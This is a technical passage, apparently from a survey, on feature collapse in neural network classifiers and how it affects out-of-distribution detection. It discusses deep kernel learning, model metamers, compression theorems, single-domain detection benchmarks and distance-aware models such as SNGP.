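Here σ² is the variance of the observation noise, I is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. The determinant term penalizes complexity, and the other term measures how well the model fits the data.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk proved in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) that when the kernel matrix K has a learnable overall scale, the data-fit term equals −N/2 at the optimum, whatever the features are. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) infer that the objective can then improve only through the determinant of K. For two training points with correlation ρ and no noise, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 1 for uncorrelated points, 0.19 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. As the feature extractor f moves the two points together, the determinant goes to zero and −½ log |K| grows without limit.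 On this argument, the objective improves when the extractor maps different inputs to nearly the same features.

*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) disputes the step from the lemma to the determinant. The best overall scale depends on the features and the targets, which brings data fit back into the objective. In the two-point case, with the scale at its best value, raising the correlation from 0 to ρ changes log p(y) by +½ log[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] if both targets are 1, and by −½ log[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] if they are 1 and −1. At ρ = 0.99, these changes are +2.65 and −2.65. The objective therefore rewards merging points that share a target and penalizes merging points with opposite targets.

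This narrows the argument, but the effect remains. Ober and colleagues found that deep kernel learning on a toy problem with 200 points made almost all the points nearly perfectly correlated. They also found that runs with less correlation ended with a worse objective.

Little of the proof carries over to softmax classifiers. Cross-entropy has no determinant, and because it is a sum of one term per example, no term depends on the distance between two feature vectors. Even for Gaussian processes, the determinant covers only the training points, and the proof concerns merging those points with one another. The paper supports its further claim, that OOD inputs are mapped onto the training points, with illustrations and experiments. Cross-entropy training can also merge training points of the same class, as in neural collapse, but that does not determine where OOD inputs are mapped. The freedom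 of f does carry over, since a neural network can move the data points, whereas a Gaussian process on raw inputs cannot.

Cross-entropy training provably causes exact feature collapse in one special case. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, consider inputs whose coordinates are independent of one another given the label. A single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes, and at least one other coordinate also separates them, but only with a more complicated boundary. They prove that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up with just two distinct hidden units, both of which depend only on the coordinate where a single threshold suffices. Two inputs that agree on this coordinate then have identical features, however much they differ elsewhere, so training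 has discarded other coordinates that were useful for the task.

Morwani and colleagues looked for the same effect on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They froze a pretrained ResNet-50, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained a network with one hidden layer on top. Its accuracy was 79.5%. When they kept the input's components along 10 directions and replaced the rest with those of another image, accuracy on the original image's label only fell to 75.9%. When they replaced those 10 components instead, it fell to 9.3%, about chance level. Replacing the other components still changed the logits by about a third in relative terms, so the logits depended on them to some extent.

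Theoretical results for deeper networks are mixed, and none of those described here covers a ResNet trained on photographs. Le and Jegelka (2022) show in *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* that deep networks without nonlinearities, trained on separable data with a loss of the cross-entropy type, converge to weight matrices of rank 1. The first layer of such a network reduces each input to its position along a single direction and discards the rest. They extend the result to the last few linear layers of some ReLU networks and show that it fails in general for ReLU layers. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) prove in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* that training ReLU networks need not minimize rank, even for most datasets of two points, but that sufficiently deep ones do tend towards low rank in several settings. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU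 Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) finds a low-rank bias in two-layer leaky ReLU networks.

### Whether an extreme but irrelevant value should raise an alarm

A detector that doesn't flag (1, 1000) may be correct. Van Amersfoort and colleagues contrast two readings of x2. If the variables are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a wildly abnormal x2. If x2 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data and the loss are the same in both cases.

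Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label applies, not whether the input is OOD. They tested a method that represents uncertainty about the network's weights, and found that as the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network. In the two-feature example, enough data would make such a model almost as confident at (1, 1000) as at (1, 0). That confidence is justified if the sign of x1 still determines the label when x2 is 1000, but the training data contain nothing close to a test of this.

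The DUQ paper describes it as natural to prefer the decisions of a generative model, which models how common each input is. Under the Gaussian that produced the training data, (1, 1000) is less likely than (1, 0) by a factor of e^500,000, so a generative model would flag it. It would flag the planet's temperature just as strongly, because density does not measure relevance. Sensitivity to every feature also causes false alarms. A detector that flagged a patient whenever any of 1,000 independent measurements lay more than four standard deviations from its mean would flag about 6% of ordinary patients.

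DUQ compromises by making the model sensitive to input changes in general and building in the few invariances known to be harmless, such as invariance to small shifts of an image. The paper acknowledges that this can make accurate classification harder, since the model must represent changes that don't affect the label. A user with a table of measurements can delete an irrelevant column, such as the planet's temperature, before training, but nobody can list every change to a photograph that the model should ignore.

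## How training discards information the labels do not need

Every trained classifier ignores many changes to its input. Its feature extractor f is invariant to a change if the change leaves the features z the same. An invariance is useful when the change doesn't matter, as when a truck moves two pixels sideways. It causes feature collapse when the change turns a familiar input into an out-of-distribution (OOD) one. Information theory provides a way to measure how much information about the input f keeps, and some researchers have used it to argue that supervised training discards too much.

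### Sufficient and minimal representations

Entropy, which measures how spread out a classifier's probabilities are, also measures the uncertainty of any variable with a finite number of values. With logarithms in base 2 its unit is the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely colours has 2 bits. The mutual information between the features z and the label y is the amount by which knowing z reduces the uncertainty about y:

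I(z; y) = H(y) − H(y | z)

Here H(y | z) is the average entropy of y once z is known. Replacing y with x in the same formula gives I(x; z), the amount of information the features retain about the input.

Suppose every training picture shows a ball or a cube that is red, green, blue or yellow. All eight combinations are equally common, and the label is the shape. The shape and color together then carry 3 bits of information, and the label carries 1 bit.

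| Representation z | I(x; z) | I(z; y) | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 3 bits | 1 bit | yes | no |
| Shape, and whether the colour is red or yellow | 2 bits | 1 bit | yes | no |
| Shape only | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes | yes |
| Colour only | 2 bits | 0 bits | no | no |

A representation z of a picture x is sufficient for the label y if I(x; y | z) = 0, meaning that someone who knows z would learn nothing more about the label from the picture. A sufficient representation is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient representation. Shape is a minimal sufficient representation of these toys, because anyone who has another sufficient representation can work out the shape from it.

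If the classifier is given a picture of an orange and z contains only shape, the fruit has exactly the same features as a ball, which is exact feature collapse. If z also contains colour, a detector may be able to flag the fruit because no training toy was orange. Both representations classify the toys perfectly, so the labels alone give no reason to prefer the one that keeps colour.

### What an invertible classifier ignores

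Ordinary networks reduce an image to far fewer numbers, which makes it hard to recover what they dropped. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided this problem with an invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as the image has pixel values and discards no information. A fixed subset of the output numbers, z_s, serves as the logits. The classifier does not use the remaining numbers, z_n, which the paper calls nuisance variables. Running the network in reverse turns any combination of z_s and z_n into an image.

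In a two-pixel version, an image (a, b) has one logit, s = a + b, and one nuisance variable, n = b. Inverting this map gives b = n and a = s − n. Image A is (3, 1), so s = 4 and n = 1. Image B is (0, 5), so s = 5 and n = 5. Combining A's logit with B's nuisance variable gives s = 4 and n = 5, and so the image (−1, 5), which looks much like B but has the same logit as A.

Jacobsen and colleagues did the same with a network trained on ImageNet. The composites looked like the images that supplied the nuisance variables, but all 1,000 class probabilities exactly matched those of the images that supplied the logits. The classifier was reasonably accurate for its time, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

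This classifier uses only the logits, so they serve as its features, and equal logits amount to identical features. But a person would usually give the composite image B's label, which is one of the training labels. If OOD means that no training label fits, the composite is a misclassified image, not a case of feature collapse. The finding is broader than feature collapse in one respect, because the logits had lost information that distinguishes the network's own classes, not just information about unfamiliar inputs.

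To check whether invertible networks were a special case, Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to alter images until an ordinary ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same logits as a different image. This also worked, but it is weaker evidence about the features because ResNet-152 has 2,048 features and only 1,000 logits. Its features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit.

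### Why cross-entropy gets the blame

The argument in the 2018 paper starts from the fact that an invertible network preserves all the information about the label. That information splits into two parts:

I(x; y) = I(z_s; y) + I(z_n; y | z_s)

Training with cross-entropy increases I(z_s; y). Once the logits determine the label, the last term is zero and further training gains almost nothing, even if z_n alone would determine the label. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by training a separate classifier on the nuisance variables of a finished network. It was more accurate than the logits, so the network had left a great deal of evidence about the label unused.

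Independence cross-entropy is an alternative loss that discourages the network from leaving information about the label in z_n, the numbers its logits z_s ignore. A second classifier tries to predict the label from z_n, and the main network learns to make that classifier fail while still classifying correctly itself. If it succeeds completely, I(z_n; y) = 0, meaning z_n contains no information about the label. The logits then hold all the information about the label that new inputs contain, even if the data change after training, provided that z_n does not become more informative about the label and that z_n and z_s do not reveal more about it jointly than they do separately.

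As a test, Jacobsen and colleagues added shortcuts to MNIST. In one version, a single pixel at the left edge of the image encoded the digit's class during training and was absent in the test images. In the other, each digit class had its own kind of background texture during training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The table gives test error rates. Training error was below 0.6% in every case.

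| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 38 points comes from comparing an invertible network with a ResNet. On the same invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 points in the pixel test and 14 points in the texture test, but the remaining errors were far above those of an ordinary digit classifier.

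Independence cross-entropy would not necessarily prevent feature collapse. It trains the network to put all the information that predicts the label into the logits, but a toy's colour doesn't predict its shape. A network could therefore minimise the loss and still give the orange the same logits as a ball.

### Metamers

In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from white noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those that a natural photograph produced. They accepted an image only if the network assigned it the same class as the photograph and if, on three different measures, the two sets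 of activations matched far more closely than those of two random natural images.

Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Twenty-two participants saw metamers of five standard ImageNet networks, and 21 saw metamers of five networks trained on larger datasets. People recognised metamers made from early layers, which resemble the original photograph. Their accuracy fell to near chance on metamers made from the last layers, although the networks still classified these images as reliably as the photographs. Many of these images looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result when participants had to pick the spoken word from 793 options.

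A noise-like image that no label fits is OOD by any definition, so these metamers come closer to feature collapse than the composites of 2018 do. The collapse is not exact, because the activations match only approximately. A nearest-neighbour detector would still rate a metamer and its photograph almost equally, since their distances to the nearest training features differ by at most the small mismatch between their activations. A score based on class Gaussians gives more weight to directions in which the training features barely vary, so a small mismatch in those directions could be enough for it to flag the metamer as OOD.

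Training without labels can have the same effect. Feather and colleagues also tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to ignore some changes to an image, and people could hardly recognise the metamers from their final layers either. Training on stylised images, which reduces a network's reliance on texture, made no difference. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, made the metamers considerably easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs.

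Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) generated metamers from several networks, switching between them every ten steps. When the ensemble contained four convolutional networks, other networks recognised the late-layer metamers at an average rate of 0.42, compared with less than 0.2 in most earlier experiments. Ensembles of standard vision transformers, which do not use convolution, produced no such improvement. Because the recognition scores come from networks, they are only indirect evidence of what a person would see.

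The appearance of a metamer also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search. For the late layers of standard networks, it found invariant images that other networks recognised much more often than gradient-made metamers, even though the images lay farther from the reference photograph. The noise-like metamers of 2023 therefore show only part of what a network ignores.

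*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a local formula for the size of the ignored set. If the input has d numbers and the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each input number) has rank r, there are d − r independent directions in which a tiny change to the input leaves the features unchanged. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and r is at most 512, so there are at least 2,560 such directions at every image. The same minimum applies to an untrained ResNet-18, so it does not measure the effect of training.

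Xu and colleagues study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from each node's own data and its neighbours. On Cora, a standard graph dataset, they kept the links and replaced the node data with new data generated to match the activations of the first layer. For a graph convolutional network, the cosine similarity between the new data and the old was only 0.11, but 96.4% of nodes kept their predicted class. Changing the links instead did not work, as the generated graphs were almost identical in structure to the originals, yet only about 80% of nodes kept their class. Xu and colleagues suggest that structural metamers, graphs with different links that produce the same activations, do not exist for the two networks tested, but their results show only that this method did not find any.

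These constructed inputs prove that collisions exist but can't be used to estimate how often they occur. An optimizer searches all possible images for one that matches, and almost no possible image resembles anything a camera would record. Metamers matter to someone defending a classifier against an attacker who can run the same search. Estimating how many house numbers or mislabelled scans share features with training images requires a sample of house numbers or scans.

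### A theorem for training sets with a single domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* aims to show that such collisions are unavoidable for one kind of training set. Many practical classifiers see images from a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Whatever marks an image as a tissue slide is the same across all the classes, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The paper's theorem states that supervised training must then discard it. The proof rests on these premises:

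1. The features z are a function of the input x, with no randomness. It follows that z contains nothing about the label that x does not.
2. The features are sufficient for the label.
3. The input consists of two statistically independent parts, the domain features x_d and the class features x_y.
4. The label depends only on x_y. The domain depends only on x_d and is the same for every training image.
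5. Among all sufficient representations, training finds one that minimizes I(x; z) − βI(z; y), where β sets the balance between compressing the input and predicting the label.

The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0.

Every sufficient representation z has I(z; y) = H(y), because the input determines the label. The only term that training can still reduce is I(x; z), which equals H(z) because z is a function of x. Since z must determine the label, H(z) is at least H(y), with equality only if z contains the label and nothing else. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so at this minimum z carries no information about x_d.

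In the toy example, the theorem implies that the representation contains only the shape. It also implies the loss of much more than domain information, because if z contains only the label, every training image of a class has the same features, as in complete neural collapse. *Domain Feature Collapse* describes the loss of domain information as an inevitable consequence of optimization, whatever the architecture or training settings. This follows from the theorem's premises, so how far it applies to ordinary training depends on how well that training satisfies them.

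### Where the premises depart from ordinary training

The objective in the theorem is not the cross-entropy loss. For any features z, the average cross-entropy is at least H(y | z), so

I(z; y) ≥ H(y) − L

and lowering the loss L raises a guaranteed minimum for I(z; y). Nothing in L penalizes I(x; z). A network that keeps both the colour and the shape of the toys can reach the same loss as one that keeps only the shape. The paper presents the loss of supervised learning as a variation of the objective with the compression term, and concedes that real training may not produce a minimal representation.

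Compression could still come from elsewhere in the training procedure. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a 2026 paper from the same research group, lists weight decay, the preference of gradient descent for simple solutions, and the random cropping and colour changes that engineers apply to training images. Its linear example shows weight decay at work. An input is x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1, a is a fixed direction, and s is variation that has nothing to do with the label. The features are z = Ax for a matrix A, and the classifier computes w·z. The objective is

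average of log(1 + exp(−y w·Ax)) + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖A‖²)

Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best A has no such part. Shifting the input in one of those directions then leaves z unchanged. If λ is zero, this argument no longer holds, because A can pass on the extra directions without raising the loss as long as w ignores them. Cross-entropy therefore allows the collapse here, but weight decay causes it, just as weight decay erased the irrelevant input in the two-feature example.

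Researchers disagree about whether deep networks in general compress their inputs. *Domain Feature Collapse* relies on 2017 experiments in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the mutual information I(x; z) fall during the later part of training. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that this fall came from activation functions that level off at both ends, and that networks with the more common ReLU units mostly did not show it. The dispute is hard to settle partly because I(x; z) is generally infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, so the measured value depends on how the experimenter rounds the activations.

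Invertible networks show that f does not have to destroy information for a classifier to reach good accuracy. iRevNet, one of the models that Jacobsen and colleagues compare, is invertible up to its last linear layer, so two different images can never have the same features and exact collapse is impossible. Its error on ImageNet was 26.7%, two percentage points above that of ResNet-50. However, ImageNet has many domains, and inputs can still lie very close together in the features of an invertible network.

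The theorem's most serious gap is that minimal and sufficient features can differ in how they respond to a property that never varied in training. Suppose the photographer placed every toy on grey cloth. The cloth's entropy is then zero, so its mutual information with any representation is zero, even if the representation is a perfect copy of the picture. Consider one extractor that returns the toy's shape and ignores the background, and another that returns the shape if the background is grey and the number 99 otherwise. They give identical features for every training picture, so they have the same loss and the same mutual information, and both are minimal and sufficient. A toy on a beach gets the same features as the training toys of its shape from the first extractor, but the second returns 99, which makes the toy easy to detect.

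The proof excludes variables with zero entropy, so it applies only to domain features that vary at least a little within the domain, such as the brightness of a slide. It shows that an ideally compressed z ignores this variation, but leaves open what f does with values of x_d that never occur in training. Detecting images from other domains depends on those values, so the theorem needs support from experiments on such images.

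### Detection with single-domain networks

The experiments in *Domain Feature Collapse* use 11 datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food, playing cards and yoga poses. For each dataset, the researchers held back a third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five random choices of classes. The held-back classes serve as OOD inputs from the same domain. The OOD inputs from other domains are chest X-rays and images from standard collections such as MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

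This paper and *Beyond the Class Subspace* reverse the usual definition of FPR@95. They report the share of in-distribution images that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Lower is still better, and a score that does no better than chance still gives 95%. The table shows averages over ten datasets, without the rock photographs. DINOv2 is a network trained without labels on a very broad collection of images, and "frozen" means it had no further training.

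| Network | Score | Held-back classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Distance to nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Distance to class Gaussians | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Distance to nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | Distance to nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |

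The two DINOv2 rows are the best evidence that training on a single domain does damage. Before fine-tuning, the features separated images from other domains almost perfectly, and the score flagged only 0.9% of in-distribution images. After fine-tuning on the labels of one domain, the same architecture and score flagged 25.4%, but the model became better at recognising held-back classes from that domain.

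The fine-tuned ResNet-50 had 38.9% with softmax confidence and 16.2% with class Gaussians, both far below the 95% that complete collapse would give. On average, images from other domains were easier to detect than images of new classes from the training domain.

The paper's abstract gives 53% for MNIST digits, but in the detailed results, that figure is the average over eight outside datasets for a ResNet-50 trained on slides of colon tissue, with softmax confidence as the score. The result for MNIST alone is 38.2%. Results range from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for pictures of textures, which is no better than guessing. With class Gaussians, the same network's result for textures is 13.2%, so its features had kept most of the difference between tissue and textures, but softmax confidence did not reflect it.

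Fano's inequality, which the paper uses to extend its theorem to partial collapse, turns these results into an estimate of the information that remains. Take an equal mixture of in-distribution images and images from other domains, so that the domain d has 1 bit of entropy. If some rule based on z guesses the domain with error rate e, then

I(d; z) ≥ 1 − H(e)

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For the colon network, the class Gaussians give an average FPR@95 of 12.5% and miss 5% of the OOD images, so e is 8.75% and H(e) is 0.43. The features therefore contain at least 0.57 of the 1 bit. Using softmax confidence, e is 29% and the guaranteed minimum is only 0.13 bits. A low minimum does not show that the information is missing, because a better score may find it, as the class Gaussians do here. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that its experiments establish only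 such lower bounds and do not measure whether I(d; z) is zero.

Training these networks on one domain weakens the separation between domains in their features, sometimes severely, but some separation remains, so "inevitable" is too strong. Softmax confidence misses much of the remaining separation. The benchmark has no matching networks trained on several domains, so it cannot show how much of the weakening is due to training on a single domain.

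The paper's remedy is a filter that runs before the usual detector. It computes the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image in the features of frozen DINOv2, and flags the image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training images. The usual detector is then applied to the images that pass. Adding the filter to the nearest-neighbour score of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 reduced its FPR@95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the figure for held-back classes almost unchanged, at 64.3%. The filter worked poorly for the rock photographs, where the rate was still 52.5%, because unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, had raised the threshold so much that many images from other domains passed. Using the 98th percentile instead lowered the rate to 27.9%.

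DINOv2 may have been trained on images much like those in the public test collections, which would make the filter look better than it is. The paper addresses this by testing on chest X-rays, which are less likely to have been in the training data. Frozen DINOv2 separated them from colon slides with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

### Teacher-guided training

*Beyond the Class Subspace* tries to keep the domain information in the classifier's own features, so that no second network has to run after training. Its method, teacher-guided training, uses frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and another network, the student, as the classifier:

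1. The teacher computes features u(x) for every training image, and the average for each class.
2. A projection removes from u(x) the directions in which the class averages differ. The remainder describes how images vary within a class, for instance in style or lighting.
3. A small extra network attached to the student learns to predict this remainder from the student's features z.
4. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual remainders.

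If the student's features contained only the label, the extra network could not predict the remainder, so the added term counteracts the compression that the theorem describes. Engineers discard the teacher and the extra network after training, so classification takes no more computation than before.

The paper tests the method on eight single-domain datasets, again with about a third of the classes held out. The table gives FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 student pretrained on ImageNet.

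| Score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, with teacher | Same domain, ordinary | Same domain, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Distance to class Gaussians | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |

Every score improved on average, and the features spread over more directions, with their effective rank rising in 39 of 40 training runs (from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon slides, for example). Classification accuracy mostly stayed within 0.1 points or improved, but it fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. A ResNet-50 can therefore retain more domain information while learning the same labels about as well, which suggests that training does not inevitably discard this information.

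The DINOv2 teacher learned from a far broader set of images, so the improvement may come from distinctions the student never had, rather than from recovering information lost in single-domain training. The student also remained well short of its teacher, with a rate of 13.9% on other domains, against 1.1% for class Gaussians fitted to the teacher's own features. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, its rate fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The paper attributes this to such a student starting out too similar to its teacher to learn much from it.

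The geometry measurements give the compression account mixed support. In ordinary ResNet-50 networks, within-class variation was at most 7% of total feature variance on five of the eight datasets, close to the single point per class that the theorem describes. But low variance doesn't imply little information, because dividing a feature by 1,000 reduces its variance a million-fold and rescaling can undo this. This probably explains why class Gaussians, which rescale each direction by its variance, do so much better than softmax confidence. In nearly all runs, OOD images also had more energy than in-distribution images in the directions that the classes don't use, even without the teacher.

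If compression caused the failures, the least compressed features should detect other domains best, but the differences between datasets do not follow this order either. The rock photographs had the least compressed features, with 90% of the variance within classes. Yet in *Domain Feature Collapse*, the ResNet-50 trained on rocks had an FPR@95 of 44.2% on other domains with class Gaussians, while the network trained on kidney tissue, one of the most compressed, had 3.8%. The rock dataset has only about 1,500 training images, some of them odd, so the comparison is not clean. It does show that a wide spread of features within each class is not enough to keep other domains apart from the training data.

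## Distance between inputs and distance between features

In the two-feature example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are a thousand units apart, but an extractor that keeps only x1 gives them the same feature. Much of the literature explains feature collapse as f mapping an input far from the training data to a feature close to those of the training data. The natural remedy is a distance-aware model, whose uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data. This requires a meaningful distance between inputs, which is easy to define when each input is two measurements but hard when it is a photograph.

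### Defining distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, define the property and propose SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), a classifier designed to have it. A model is distance-aware if some summary of its output, u(x), such as the entropy or the variance, depends on x only through its distance from the training data:

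u(x) = v(d(x)), where d(x) = average of ‖x − x′‖² over the training inputs x′

Here v is an increasing function, and ‖x − x′‖ is any distance that suits the data, such as difference in meaning for sentences.

Taken literally, the formula can make a model most certain where there is no training data. With two training inputs, at −5 and 5, the average squared distance is 50 at either input but only 25 at 0, so a model that fits the definition is most certain midway between them. A Gaussian process, which Liu and colleagues give as the classic distance-aware model, does the reverse. With a length scale of 1 and no noise, its variance is zero at the two training inputs and almost 1 midway between them. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) drops the square, but the average distance is then 5 at both inputs and everywhere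 between them, so a model that fits this version is as certain midway between the inputs as at them.

*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) instead uses the distance to the nearest training point. This distance is zero at −5 and 5 and rises towards the middle, which is how people usually understand the idea. The paper also allows distances other than straight-line distance, such as the length of the shortest path along the surface on which the data lie.

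*Draining Fictitious Knots* and *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) both use distance to bound the model's error. If the true function and the learned function each change by at most L per unit of distance, the gap between them can grow by at most 2L per unit as an input moves away from a training point. With L = 1 and a perfect fit at the training point, the error three units away is at most 6. The bound is useful only if L is known for the true function and that function changes slowly under the chosen distance.

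### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues derive the need for distance awareness from a game against nature. The model chooses class probabilities for every input, nature chooses the true labels, and the model incurs a loss such as cross-entropy. The training data determine nature's choices on familiar inputs, but nature can choose any labels on all other inputs, so there the model can only limit its worst-case loss.

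Suppose a ten-class network gives an unfamiliar picture a probability of 0.99 for truck and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine classes. If the true label is frog, the loss is −log 0.0011, or 6.8. Ten equal probabilities cost −log 0.1, or 2.3, whatever the label. Any unequal choice gives some class less than 0.1, and nature can pick that class, so the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. The proof covers a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The best overall strategy is

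p(y | x) = P(x is familiar) × p_classifier(y | x) + P(x is unfamiliar) × 1/K

If the model's estimated probability that a picture is familiar is 0.5, the probability of "truck" falls from 0.99 to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.545.

Liu and colleagues (2022) call the uniform prediction conservative because it assumes that the true class is always as different as possible from the predicted one. That is rarely the case in practice. For example, when a network trained on CIFAR-10 sees a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, "truck" is a sensible answer, and a uniform prediction discards it.

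The game also assumes that every input has one of the K labels, since otherwise the loss is undefined. A badly blurred dog still has one of these labels, but a house number does not. For house numbers, the argument for low confidence has to be the practical one that it warns the user, but a uniform prediction is a poor warning because it looks the same as the prediction for an extremely ambiguous input.

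Liu and colleagues conclude from the formula that the model must have a good notion of distance from the training data. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the formula needs the probability that x is familiar, and a density estimate or a detector fitted to OOD examples could also supply it. The definition of distance awareness also lets the researcher choose the distance. If the distance were 0 between two familiar inputs and 1 between a familiar and an unfamiliar one, every perfect test of familiarity would count as distance-aware. The requirement is therefore substantive only if the distance is defined independently of familiarity.

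### Distance from the decision boundary

A softmax layer's probabilities depend on the distance from the feature vector z to the decision boundaries between classes. With two classes, the boundary is the set of feature vectors at which both classes have probability 0.5, and the logit is proportional to the distance of z from it. With more classes, the log of the ratio between any two classes' probabilities is proportional to the distance of z from the boundary between them.

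The table uses the linear model from the two-feature example, whose boundary is at x1 = 0 and whose training data are centred on (0, 0).

| Input | Distance from the boundary | Distance from the centre of the data | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.599 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
| (1, 1000) | 1 | 1,000 | 0.982 |

The model is least confident in the densest part of the data, because that part is closest to the boundary. At the input (10, 0), which is far from both the data and the boundary, the model extrapolates a confidence about 4 × 10^−18 below 1.

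Liu and colleagues (2022) describe distance from the decision boundary and distance from the training data as reasonable measures of uncertainty. If test inputs always come from the same source as the training data, distance from the boundary can be used to find the ambiguous ones. If the source may change and mistakes are dangerous, they recommend distance from the training data.

### A Gaussian process before and after a feature extractor

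A Gaussian process on the raw inputs would flag (1, 1000). Take the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) and one noise-free training point at (1, 0), where the logit is 4. At distance r from that point, the prediction has

mean = 4 exp(−r²/2) and variance = 1 − exp(−r²)

At the training point, the variance is 0. One unit away, the variance is 0.632 and the mean is 2.43. At (1, 1000), the variance differs from 1 by about 10^−434,294 and the mean is practically zero, so each class gets a probability of 0.5.

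If the extractor f(x) = x1 is applied first, the training point and (1, 1000) both have the feature 1. For (1, 1000), r is then 0, the variance is 0, the mean is 4 and the confidence is 0.982, the same as for the training point itself. The Gaussian process still works as designed, but it can only measure distance between features, so it would flag (5, 0), whose feature is four units away, and not (1, 1000).

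The network that van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on two clusters of points in 2021 also moves a distant point on top of one class. A Gaussian process using these features would be unable to distinguish that point from the class's training data. A second extractor, with residual connections and spectral normalization, roughly keeps the relative positions of the points. The comparison shows that training can produce collapse in two dimensions, but not how often it does so with images.

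SNGP addresses both parts of the problem by replacing the last linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constraining f to preserve distances. The approximation weakens the first change because it uses a fixed number of random features. This makes the output layer a linear model, whose uncertainty shrinks everywhere as data accumulate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested SNGP on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, it was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million it was as certain there as near the data.

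### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The condition on f has two bounds, which must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′:

L1 ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L2 ‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L1 ≤ L2

A map that satisfies both bounds is bi-Lipschitz. According to *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025), the upper bound rules out over-sensitivity, in which a tiny change to the input moves the features a long way, and the lower bound rules out feature collapse. The map f(x) = x1 satisfies the upper bound with L2 = 1 but no lower bound, because it sends (1, 0) and (1, 1000), which are 1,000 units apart, to the same point.

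If L1 is positive but small, inputs far from the data can still have features close to those of the data. For example, the map f(x) = (x1, 0.001·x2) is bi-Lipschitz with L1 = 0.001 and L2 = 1. It maps (1, 1000) to a point one unit from the features of (1, 0), where the Gaussian process has a variance of 0.632. The input (1, 10) is ten standard deviations from the centre of the data, but its features are only 0.01 from those of (1, 0), and the variance there is 0.0001.

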